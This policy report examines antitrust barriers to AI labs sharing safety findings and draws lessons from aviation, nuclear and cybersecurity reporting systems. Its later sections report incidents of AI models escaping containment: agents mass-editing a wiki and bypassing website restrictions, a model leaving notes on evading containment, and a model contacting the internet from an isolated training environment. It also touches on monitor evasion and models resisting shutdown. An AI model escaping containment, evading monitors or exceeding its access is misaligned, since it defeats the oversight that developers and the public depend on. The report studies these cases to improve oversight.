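- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these risks
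- weaknesses that let outsiders gain unauthorised access, if this creates one of these risks or one of the four countries directs it

A jailbreak that gets a model to give advice on weapons would qualify, as would a training failure that taught a model to resist shutdown. A training failure that made a model flatter its users probably would not.

The bill is much broader than the 2015 act because it protects agreements to delay models as well as information sharing. Labs would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and the Department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to increase the risk. Companies would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information they receive.

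Senator Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) calls the protection a "targeted affirmative defense". The company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk, so even a lab with a strong defence might have to hand over documents and go through much of a lawsuit before winning. Representative Bob Latta, the House bill's lead sponsor, also offered an amendment with wording closer to the 2015 act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Under this amendment, sharing information in good faith about a covered risk would not violate antitrust law.

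Senators also tried to use the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier that year. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions, and they want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

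Most of the alleged coordination happened in public. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees of several labs, who wrote of "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

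To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Rivals may lawfully reach the same opinion, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2007, a complaint must contain facts that suggest more than similar behaviour. Companies may also lobby the government together for regulation or an exemption, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. Public statements of support seem like weak evidence unless the labs also settled terms in private. But if the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages, perhaps including records of safety meetings.

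The lawsuit is about slowing down, not sharing findings, and the plaintiffs accept that any lab may slow its own work for safety. The case may still make lawyers more cautious about sharing, because a plaintiff could claim that rivals used a private call about a training failure to arrange a slowdown. Labs can reduce this risk by keeping the two subjects separate, with a written agenda, a lawyer on the call and no discussion of release plans.

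### Arguments over an exemption

Felstead and Just Security argue that uncertainty deters sharing even when the law would probably allow it. In-house lawyers have reason to refuse a call between researchers, because approving it exposes the company to years of litigation, and no one will blame them if refusing it keeps a warning from arriving. Small companies may not be able to afford the legal review. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name antitrust as a central reason labs don't cooperate more.

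This evidence comes mostly from the companies and from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article is by people who advised the sponsors of the July bill and support it. The labs also have other reasons to keep findings to themselves, and blaming antitrust law is less embarrassing than admitting those reasons. The labs disagree about how serious the obstacle is. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", whereas Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. An exemption would probably lead labs to share more about jailbreaks and attackers. It would have less effect on what they share about training failures, which they would still want to hide from competitors.

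Most contributors opposed an antitrust exemption in a November debate on whether labs may agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)). Several thought that the rule of reason could already distinguish real safety work from collusion. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend guidance. Many would welcome such guidance, or quick answers to business review requests.

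Guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. As Just Security points out, private plaintiffs and states could still sue, and the September lawsuit came from private plaintiffs. Judges may give weight to what the agencies say, but a cautious lawyer wouldn't count on it.

Other critics argue that an exemption would help the largest companies keep out competitors. Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, said in September that labs seeking both regulation and an exemption wanted barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion. On this view, regulation raises costs for newcomers, while an exemption lets established companies agree on how fast to compete. In October, the Trump administration called the companies' request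 "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has also ruled out supporting an exemption.

Critics on the other side of politics also oppose the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*, a magazine that has long campaigned against monopolies.

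The objection that cooperation entrenches leading companies is much stronger against a coordinated slowdown than against sharing safety information. Agreeing on a pace of development protects those companies' lead, but exchanging jailbreaks gives them little advantage over newcomers, provided newcomers can join. Congress could therefore pass an exemption for sharing alone, include the 2015 act's ban on exchanging future plans, and deal with slowdowns separately. The July bill combines the two, so objections to a slowdown may also delay protection for sharing.

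### The European Union

An American exemption wouldn't protect a lab in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and a single meeting can be enough to violate it. If a lab reveals its release plans to rivals at a meeting, European courts presume that the rivals use the information unless they publicly object or report the disclosure. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines class some exchanges, such as those about future prices, as restrictions "by object", so the Commission doesn't have to prove that they affected competition. The guidelines also recommend clean teams and independent trustees for handling sensitive data.

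In the EU, as in the United States, companies can justify some cooperation by its benefits, and EU rules exempt certain joint research. But the EU's competition chief argued in September 2026 that competition between AI companies itself reduces risk, Law360 reported.

The European Commission has already had to distinguish technical cooperation between rivals from collusion. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also gave the companies written guidance on the parts of their cooperation that raised no concerns, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint work on software to control the dose. Labs planning a new kind of safety exchange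 can ask the Commission for informal guidance before they begin.

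## What aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity show about confidential sharing

Airlines, nuclear plant operators and banks also have rivals and cautious lawyers, yet they have exchanged confidential reports of near misses and attacks for decades. The Frontier Model Forum names aviation and nuclear energy as industries the AI industry can learn from.

In US aviation, individuals report mistakes to the space agency NASA, and airlines pool flight data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The companies that run American nuclear plants inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In cybersecurity, companies in the same sector warn one another through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs).

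| Question | NASA's reporting system | ASIAS | INPO | ISACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | Airlines and other operators | Plant operators | Member companies |
| What protects them? | Limited immunity from penalties | Agreements on how others may use the data | Confidentiality among members | Federal law, and labels that limit onward sharing |
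| Who removes identities? | NASA's analysts | MITRE, a non-profit | INPO keeps each plant's rating private | The centre's staff |
| What comes out? | Alerts, a newsletter, a public database | Studies of trends | Ratings, warnings, compulsory recommendations | Warnings and technical data about attacks |
| What compels participation? | Nothing | Nothing | Fellow operators and an insurer | Usually nothing |

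### Reporting a mistake to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to this crash.

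The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots. The FAA expected people to report more if their regulator never saw their names.

Suppose a pilot climbs above the assigned altitude by mistake and sends NASA a report. An analyst first checks whether it describes a crime or an accident, because NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached. If it describes neither, the analyst may contact the pilot for more detail. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

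The stamped strip becomes useful if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the pilot reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it
- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show a lack of competence
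- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years

A separate rule stops the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, to penalise someone, except for crimes and accidents. This goes further than the 2002 infrastructure law, which does not rule out indirect use.

NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month early on and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates about 126,000 a year. Airlines forward 85% of these from their own reporting systems, so some of the growth comes from easier reporting rather than more dangerous flying. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

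By April 2026, NASA's confidential aviation reporting system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, to organisations that could fix a hazard. NASA credits the reports with helping to shape a 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. It acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. Aircraft, navigation and training also improved over those decades, and nobody can separate the system's effect from theirs.

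### Pooled flight data and the Washington collision

Crews don't report everything, so since 2007 ASIAS has combined their reports with recordings from the aircraft. According to ASIAS, its members include 45 commercial airlines. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, holds the airlines' data with identities removed, under agreements that govern its use. The airlines therefore don't have to give their raw data to one another or to the FAA's inspectors.

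On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026), describes how much evidence of the danger already existed. An ASIAS review found 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year. But position data showed that helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month.

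ASIAS had access to those position data but did not actively monitor them. The airline whose jet crashed took part in ASIAS but could not see the data, and the Army did not take part. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

The FAA had even more data and also missed the risk. Controllers at the airport had proposed moving the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, but higher-level managers never adopted the idea. The NTSB (2026) listed the lack of proactive data sharing among the safety issues in its final report. It recommended a public database of close encounters and a process for promptly telling everyone involved in one.

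Sharing can work when a warning reaches somebody who can act on it, as it did with the operator that changed its procedures. The collision shows that people can still miss a pattern in a well-funded pool with almost every airline in it if nobody has the job of looking for it. An AI pool could easily fail the same way if labs submitted thousands of records of agents setting off alarms and each assumed that somebody else was analysing them.

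### Inspection by fellow operators

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO describes its methods in a chapter it wrote for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in May 2026.

About every two years, a plant hosts either a full review, usually by 18 to 25 experts, or a smaller visit. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and compares the plant with the industry's best practice. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the results in person. The teams include staff on loan from other operators, who learn how another plant solves its problems. Spreading such knowledge is part of the purpose of INPO's reviews, whereas METR treats knowledge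 that its researchers carry from one lab to another as a risk.

Members must also report events. They must file a tentative record within six business days for urgent cases and a complete record within 90 days for routine ones. INPO looks for patterns that a single plant might miss. For example, main generator failures serious enough to disrupt power production doubled between 1999 and 2003, so INPO sent specialists to plants. It suspended the visits when performance improved.

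INPO's two most serious kinds of warning contain recommendations that members must act on, and inspectors later check whether the plant's response worked. NASA's system has no equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum also appears to have none, based on its public documents, so a lab that receives a rival's warning through the Forum can apparently ignore it.

INPO's members may not pass its reports to outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and they are supposed to keep INPO documents out of lawsuits. Other members don't see the details of a plant's rating. But Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures the operators collectively, receives its members' evaluation reports and checks for problems that could affect whether it can insure those members. If a company resists, INPO can go to that company's chief executive or board, or the company may have to explain itself to INPO's own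 board, which represents the industry.

The government's power to license plants backs this private pressure. In 1991, the congressional audit office, GAO, found that the NRC could read INPO's evaluations but did not appear to use them in place of its own inspections. INPO's confidential evaluations therefore supplement public regulation.

Safety improved a great deal after 1979, but INPO's share of the credit is unclear. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for oil companies. It noted that nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, but credited INPO only "in part", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, also credits a strong regulator, the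 companies' own safety culture and rules that concentrate on the largest risks. INPO covers the whole American nuclear industry, so researchers have no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

### Many recipients and few contributors

A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged companies that run critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), and financial firms opened one of the first in 1999. A bank that finds a new kind of attack can send the details to the centre, whose staff can remove the bank's name and circulate a warning. A colour label on the warning shows how widely recipients may share it.

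Members can usually receive warnings without sending any, and few centres publish how many members contribute. Better figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2016. Participants' computers exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, and the government names a source only with its consent. Officials said in 2018 that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving these data, but only six were contributing.

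A 2020 audit by the department's inspector general found that the service had more participants and more data than before, but that the data often lacked the context needed to act on them, partly because few participants contributed. Another audit, published in 2024, found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Officials blamed this partly on a federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns. A pool with few active contributors can collapse when one leaves, which is also a risk for the Frontier Model Forum.

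These results are a reason not to rely on legal protection alone. Most participants received information but shared none, despite the protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The act removed some of the legal risk of sharing but gave participants no reason to do the work it involved.

The Cyber Threat Alliance, the group of security companies that Michael Daniel leads, has a reciprocity rule and scores what its members submit, which makes it harder to get by with token contributions. Its members already collect large amounts of attack data in their normal business, so contributing takes little extra work. Labs could probably set similar quotas for jailbreaks. They would have more trouble scoring reports of training failures, because one detailed explanation might be more useful than a thousand examples.

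Even an active pool may add little that is new. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied a volunteer coalition of over 4,000 members that shared information about pandemic-related attacks, and found that it mostly collected data the security industry already had. The coalition was more useful in its specialty. Existing security services had already flagged 58% of the web domains on its overall blocklist, but only 25% of those related to COVID-19. This partly supports the Frontier Model Forum's decision to keep its categories narrow, although new data do not necessarily stop attacks.

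### How well the models fit AI

An airline gains little from a rival's crash, because a crash can frighten passengers away from flying. Airlines also fly similar aircraft and use the same airports, so crews can often learn from each other's mistakes. Sharing the report that might have saved the TWA flight would have alerted competitors to a confusing instruction without teaching them how to run a better airline.

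AI labs also use similar methods to one another, but they build the models they operate, whereas airlines buy their aircraft from manufacturers. A report that an agent tried to leave its test environment resembles a pilot's report, but a description of the training that caused it is more like Boeing explaining a failed wing design to Airbus. ASIAS lists only four manufacturers among its members, and its data mainly concerns operating aircraft, not designing them. The success of aviation reporting is therefore good evidence that labs could share near misses, but not that they would share training failures.

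The Deepwater Horizon commission saw a similar problem with copying INPO in the oil industry. When it reported, the United States had only 26 nuclear utilities, and their technology was fairly uniform. Oil companies were more numerous and used more varied methods, and their executives worried about revealing proprietary techniques. AI has even fewer leading companies than nuclear power, which makes joint inspection practical, but its secrets are more like the oil industry's. An engineer inspecting a rival AI developer could learn an idea worth far more than the maintenance practices a nuclear inspector might pick up.

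NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but a pool of about six labs offers little anonymity. INPO's approach, in which members promise not to misuse what they learn, suits such a small group better than NASA's. It works less well across borders, because American export controls have forced INPO to limit what it shares with its international counterpart. Those controls could also restrict a pool that included foreign labs.

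Pilots value immunity because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. No single regulator has comparable power over every frontier developer, so none can offer all of them immunity in exchange for reports. California could promise not to fine a lab that reported a near miss, but it couldn't stop the European Commission from doing so. A private body such as the planned Standards Authority couldn't grant immunity from fines by either.

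Labs also lack the nuclear industry's shared financial risk. American reactor operators insure one another, and the law requires them to help pay for a sufficiently large accident at any plant, so each has a direct reason to care how well the others run their plants. A mutual insurer for AI labs could create the same incentive and could require inspections before insuring a lab. But it would have to set premiums without decades of accident records, and a lab confident in its own safety might refuse to share the cost of its rivals' mistakes.

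Some features of these systems would be easier to copy because they don't depend on the industry's incentives. INPO's use of a quick tentative report, followed by a complete one, fits the Frontier Model Forum's advice against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. The Forum could also require each member that receives a serious warning to state within a month how it responded, and assign one team to search all the reports for patterns.

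## What confidential channels leave out

A team searching pooled reports for patterns sees only what the labs have submitted. Outsiders rarely learn about findings that a company decides not to share.

### Incidents that stay inside a company

In mid-May 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI began posting on DseWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents eventually made more than 15,000. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the public nothing until September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after a Reuters story in which unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

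OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). That may well have been the real reason, but a second or third similar incident shows other labs that the first was not a fluke. If labs submit only incidents that seem new, an intermediary cannot see patterns. Public accounts do not appear to mention whether OpenAI had told the Forum or a government institute about the wiki in confidence.

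The Forum could publish the number of items its members submit, but this would not show how many they withhold. Suppose lab A has 50 incidents and submits 40, while lab B has 600 and submits 60. B looks more open, although it has withheld 90% of its incidents and A only 20%. A lab's count can also rise because it has more accidents, splits one event into several reports or submits trivial ones.

An outside inspector could measure completeness better by drawing a random sample from a lab's internal incident log and checking which incidents the lab had submitted. If the lab withheld a fraction *w* of them, a sample of *n* incidents will include at least one withheld incident with a probability of about

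1 − (1 − *w*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With a sample of 30, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching a lab that withholds a tenth of its incidents, but only a 26% chance of catching one that withholds a hundredth. The inspector should check all the most serious incidents and sample the rest. A lab could also keep an incident out of the log, so the inspector would need to compare the log with automatic records, such as alarms. The log still can't contain what nobody at the lab has noticed. If OpenAI learned about the wiki only weeks before September, an inspector who visited in June would have found nothing about it.

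The inspector would also need a definition of what the lab should have submitted. An OpenAI researcher said that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards (quoted in Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

Employees can reveal incidents that never reach a log. OpenAI announced a procedure on 16 September that lets any employee flag a suspected case and appeal to senior leadership if overruled, but the appeal stays inside the company. If employees had a protected route to an intermediary, they could report an omission without going to a newspaper, and the intermediary could ask the lab why it had submitted nothing. The protection would have to be strong, because a lab can often guess which member of a small team made the report.

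An intermediary could also estimate how many incidents a lab has had by comparing the lab's submissions with incidents that outsiders discover later. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a lab has submitted 24 incidents, and outsiders then discover 10 of the lab's incidents, including 4 that the intermediary already had. The lab seems to submit about 40% of its incidents, which suggests a total of 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60.

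With only 10 discoveries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The estimate also assumes that outsiders are as likely to discover a withheld incident as a submitted one. Outsiders mostly discover what happens on the public internet, so the method is of little use for failures that never leave the lab. An intermediary could still publish this percentage without describing any incident, though none appears to have done so.

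### Scoring companies on public evidence

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 kept their promises, including the promise to share information. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%.

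Four of the questions concerned information sharing:

| Question | Companies that earned the point | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 of 16 (56.3%) | The company's public documents |
| Does it share non-public information with governments? | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Has it joined a forum or mechanism for sharing? | 16 of 16 (100%) | Membership of the institute's consortium |
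| Does that forum share information on risks? | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |

Every company had joined some kind of forum, but fewer than half could point to one that shared information about risks. The method gave a company no credit for privately warning a rival unless the company said so publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep a commitment without publishing evidence, and may not be allowed to disclose what they have shared with a government.

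The scores can also be too generous. Several companies earned the last point largely for belonging to the Forum in 2024, before its members had signed their sharing agreement. The scores are therefore a better measure of what companies said about sharing than of how much they shared. *MIT Technology Review* had earlier asked the first seven signatories directly, and six replied. Its review also found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on testing models for dangers.

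Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done. A company that shares warnings confidentially could report how many it had sent and received, and how quickly, without revealing their contents. Somebody with access to the records would still have to check the report.

### Developers outside the agreements

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in the study, averaging 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. These scores reflect what companies document and don't directly measure safety, but they suggest that the Forum connects the developers that already have the most safety work to show. A developer with fewer testers probably has more to learn from other companies' mistakes.

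No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, and China is not a member of the international network of AI institutes. Developers that publish their models' weights particularly need warnings before release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter the day it hears of a jailbreak, but anyone who has downloaded published weights can keep using the flawed version. After release, a warning may mainly help people who want to exploit those copies.

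The Forum's members have reasons to exclude some developers. Members have accused Chinese companies of copying their models, and export controls may limit what they can send abroad. Material that reveals how to train a better model could also help a rival state catch up.

These reasons are much weaker for containment failures, in which a model escapes the environment its developer meant to keep it in. Telling a Chinese lab that its isolated test environment may still have a route to the internet gives it almost nothing it could use to build a stronger model. And an agent that escapes in one country can do harm in another. Besides the German wiki, OpenAI's agents got past restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics.

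Members could share such a finding among themselves first and publish a general warning once they had fixed the problem, as software companies often do with security flaws. Outsiders would get the warning late and without the detail members had received.

### Less detail or more leaks

A short account of an incident can leave out what other labs most need to know. OpenAI once said in a brief disclosure that a model had left notes about how to evade containment. The online post *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* lists basic questions the disclosure left open: which model it was; whether it was in training, testing or internal use; whether it had been through alignment training; which safeguards were running; and whether the notes reached anyone.

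The answers would affect what another lab should do. If the model had not yet had alignment training, that training might still remove the behaviour. If it had, the training had failed to prevent the behaviour, and other labs that rely on similar training would have reason to worry. But an intermediary that sanitises a report might well delete these details. Recipients of an anonymous report can't ask the source for more unless the intermediary passes on their questions.

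Detailed reports do more harm if they leak. Thurnherr points out that testers may need special methods to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and that these methods would also help someone misuse it. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies could show thieves how to steal a model. She suggests that governments might share less detailed reports more widely, which would limit the damage from a leak but give recipients less to act on.

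Leaks also become more likely with each additional reader. If *r* people read a finding and each has a probability *q* of leaking it within a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*r*</sup>.

Suppose five companies receive the finding, 20 people at each company read it, and *q* is 1 in 500. The chance of a leak within a year is 18%, rising to 33% with ten companies.

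Each new reader usually adds less risk than the one before, because someone else may already have leaked the finding. An intermediary that has sent a finding to hundreds of people therefore protects it very little by refusing one more. It may do better to send the full details to a few people who can act on them, and to write the version for wider circulation on the assumption that it will become public. However, one company with poor security could add more risk than several careful ones.

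Even a finding that reaches everyone intact can do some harm. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing between institutes could create a research "monoculture", in which nobody checks a result by another method. If every lab adopted the same monitor from a shared pool, a model that learned to evade it at one lab might be able to evade it at all of them.

### The escape of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training escaped an environment that should have had no live internet access. While working on a research question, it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training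 after a model escaped containment* (2026).

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause ended on 1 October.

OpenAI had published a report on the escape by 27 September. This met its target of six business days for cases ready to disclose, which it had set on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In the report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

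On 28 September, OpenAI then published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines on the evidence a lab should have before it continues a training run of this kind. In October, it said it would no longer give frontier models any internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

After the escape, other labs could check that their isolated environments really were isolated and test the automatic shutdown. Neither step reveals anything about how OpenAI trains its models. Other labs also had reason to take the warning seriously. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had accidentally given models internet access during testing. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company set up the model's environment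 incorrectly (Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

A private warning could have reached these labs up to a week before the public report. The table shows what each channel could have carried.

| Channel | What it could have carried | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call to a rival | A warning the same day, if OpenAI's lawyers agreed | Whether anyone called |
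| Frontier Model Forum | A description of the gap, as a vulnerability or as evidence of a model acting autonomously | Whether OpenAI submitted one, and whether other members acted on it |
| CAISI or UK AISI | A private report, which the institute could turn into general advice for other developers | Whether OpenAI sent one, and whether its agreement would allow this |
| METR | A prompt to look for the same weakness at other companies | Whether METR heard before the public did |
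| Clean team | A comparison with escapes at other labs, probably weeks later | Whether any labs have considered one |
| Enclave or cryptographic pool | A count of similar escapes, without much explanation | Whether any labs have considered one |

Getting the warning a week before the public report helps a lab that has a similar run under way, because it could check its network and shutdown system within a day or so. For a lab between runs, the public report would have been just as useful.

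It is unclear from the public accounts whether OpenAI used any of these channels. Earlier in September, before the escape, the company said it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on these issues, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes external reporting in its process for critical safety incidents, and state law may have required a report if the escape met the legal threshold. None of this shows that a warning reached another lab. Now that the escape is public, OpenAI or the Forum could say whether one did without revealing much else.

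### Private sharing or publication

A confidential channel may lead companies to publish less. A lab that has told its five fellow members about a failure can truthfully say it has shared the finding, and may then see little reason to embarrass itself by publishing it. Outside researchers could then neither check the lab's explanation nor build on it, and people who use the model would not learn of the failure. The Nightingale Collective's work on the wiki shows that outsiders can find incidents a company has not disclosed, but only because the agents involved left traces on a public site. The same problem arises when a lab publishes only part of a finding, as with the assessment of Anthropic from which the company removed most of METR's best evidence.

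Defenders of private channels can reply that much of this material would otherwise stay inside one company. The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September included one from the previous October, according to Fried and Sabin. No public report of that incident appeared for about 11 months, so a confidential report that autumn would not have replaced one, and rivals could have used the warning in the meantime. A company's lawyers may also approve sharing a report with five companies under an agreement when they would refuse to publish it.

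Both arguments can be right about different findings. OpenAI's reports in September show that a company with access to a confidential channel may still publish quickly, although OpenAI adopted its disclosure rules only after outsiders had exposed the wiki incident. There seems to have been little reason to keep the escape of 20 September secret, because the lesson was simple, the details were of little use to rivals, and developers outside the Forum needed it too. Publishing a working jailbreak before labs have a defence, however, also gives it to criminals.

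An intermediary could find out how often private sharing replaces publication by asking labs whether they plan to publish each finding they submit, then checking a year later whether they did. Suppose labs submit 100 findings and plan to publish 30, but only 10 of those appear. The channel may have kept 20 findings from the public, while giving other labs 70 that nobody had planned to publish. Labs might misstate their plans, so an inspector would need to compare their answers with internal drafts and decisions. The value of sharing the 70 would also depend on whether recipients had used them to fix anything.

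Researchers could instead measure how companies' publications changed after they joined a channel, and compare that with the change at other companies over the same period. The Forum's 2025 agreement is a weak test because it has only six members, and public incidents and new state laws also affected what they disclosed in 2026.

The Forum could run a better test by publishing each finding after 90 days unless the lab that submitted it gave a good reason to wait. If submissions then fell sharply, labs probably never meant to publish many of the findings they had shared through the channel.
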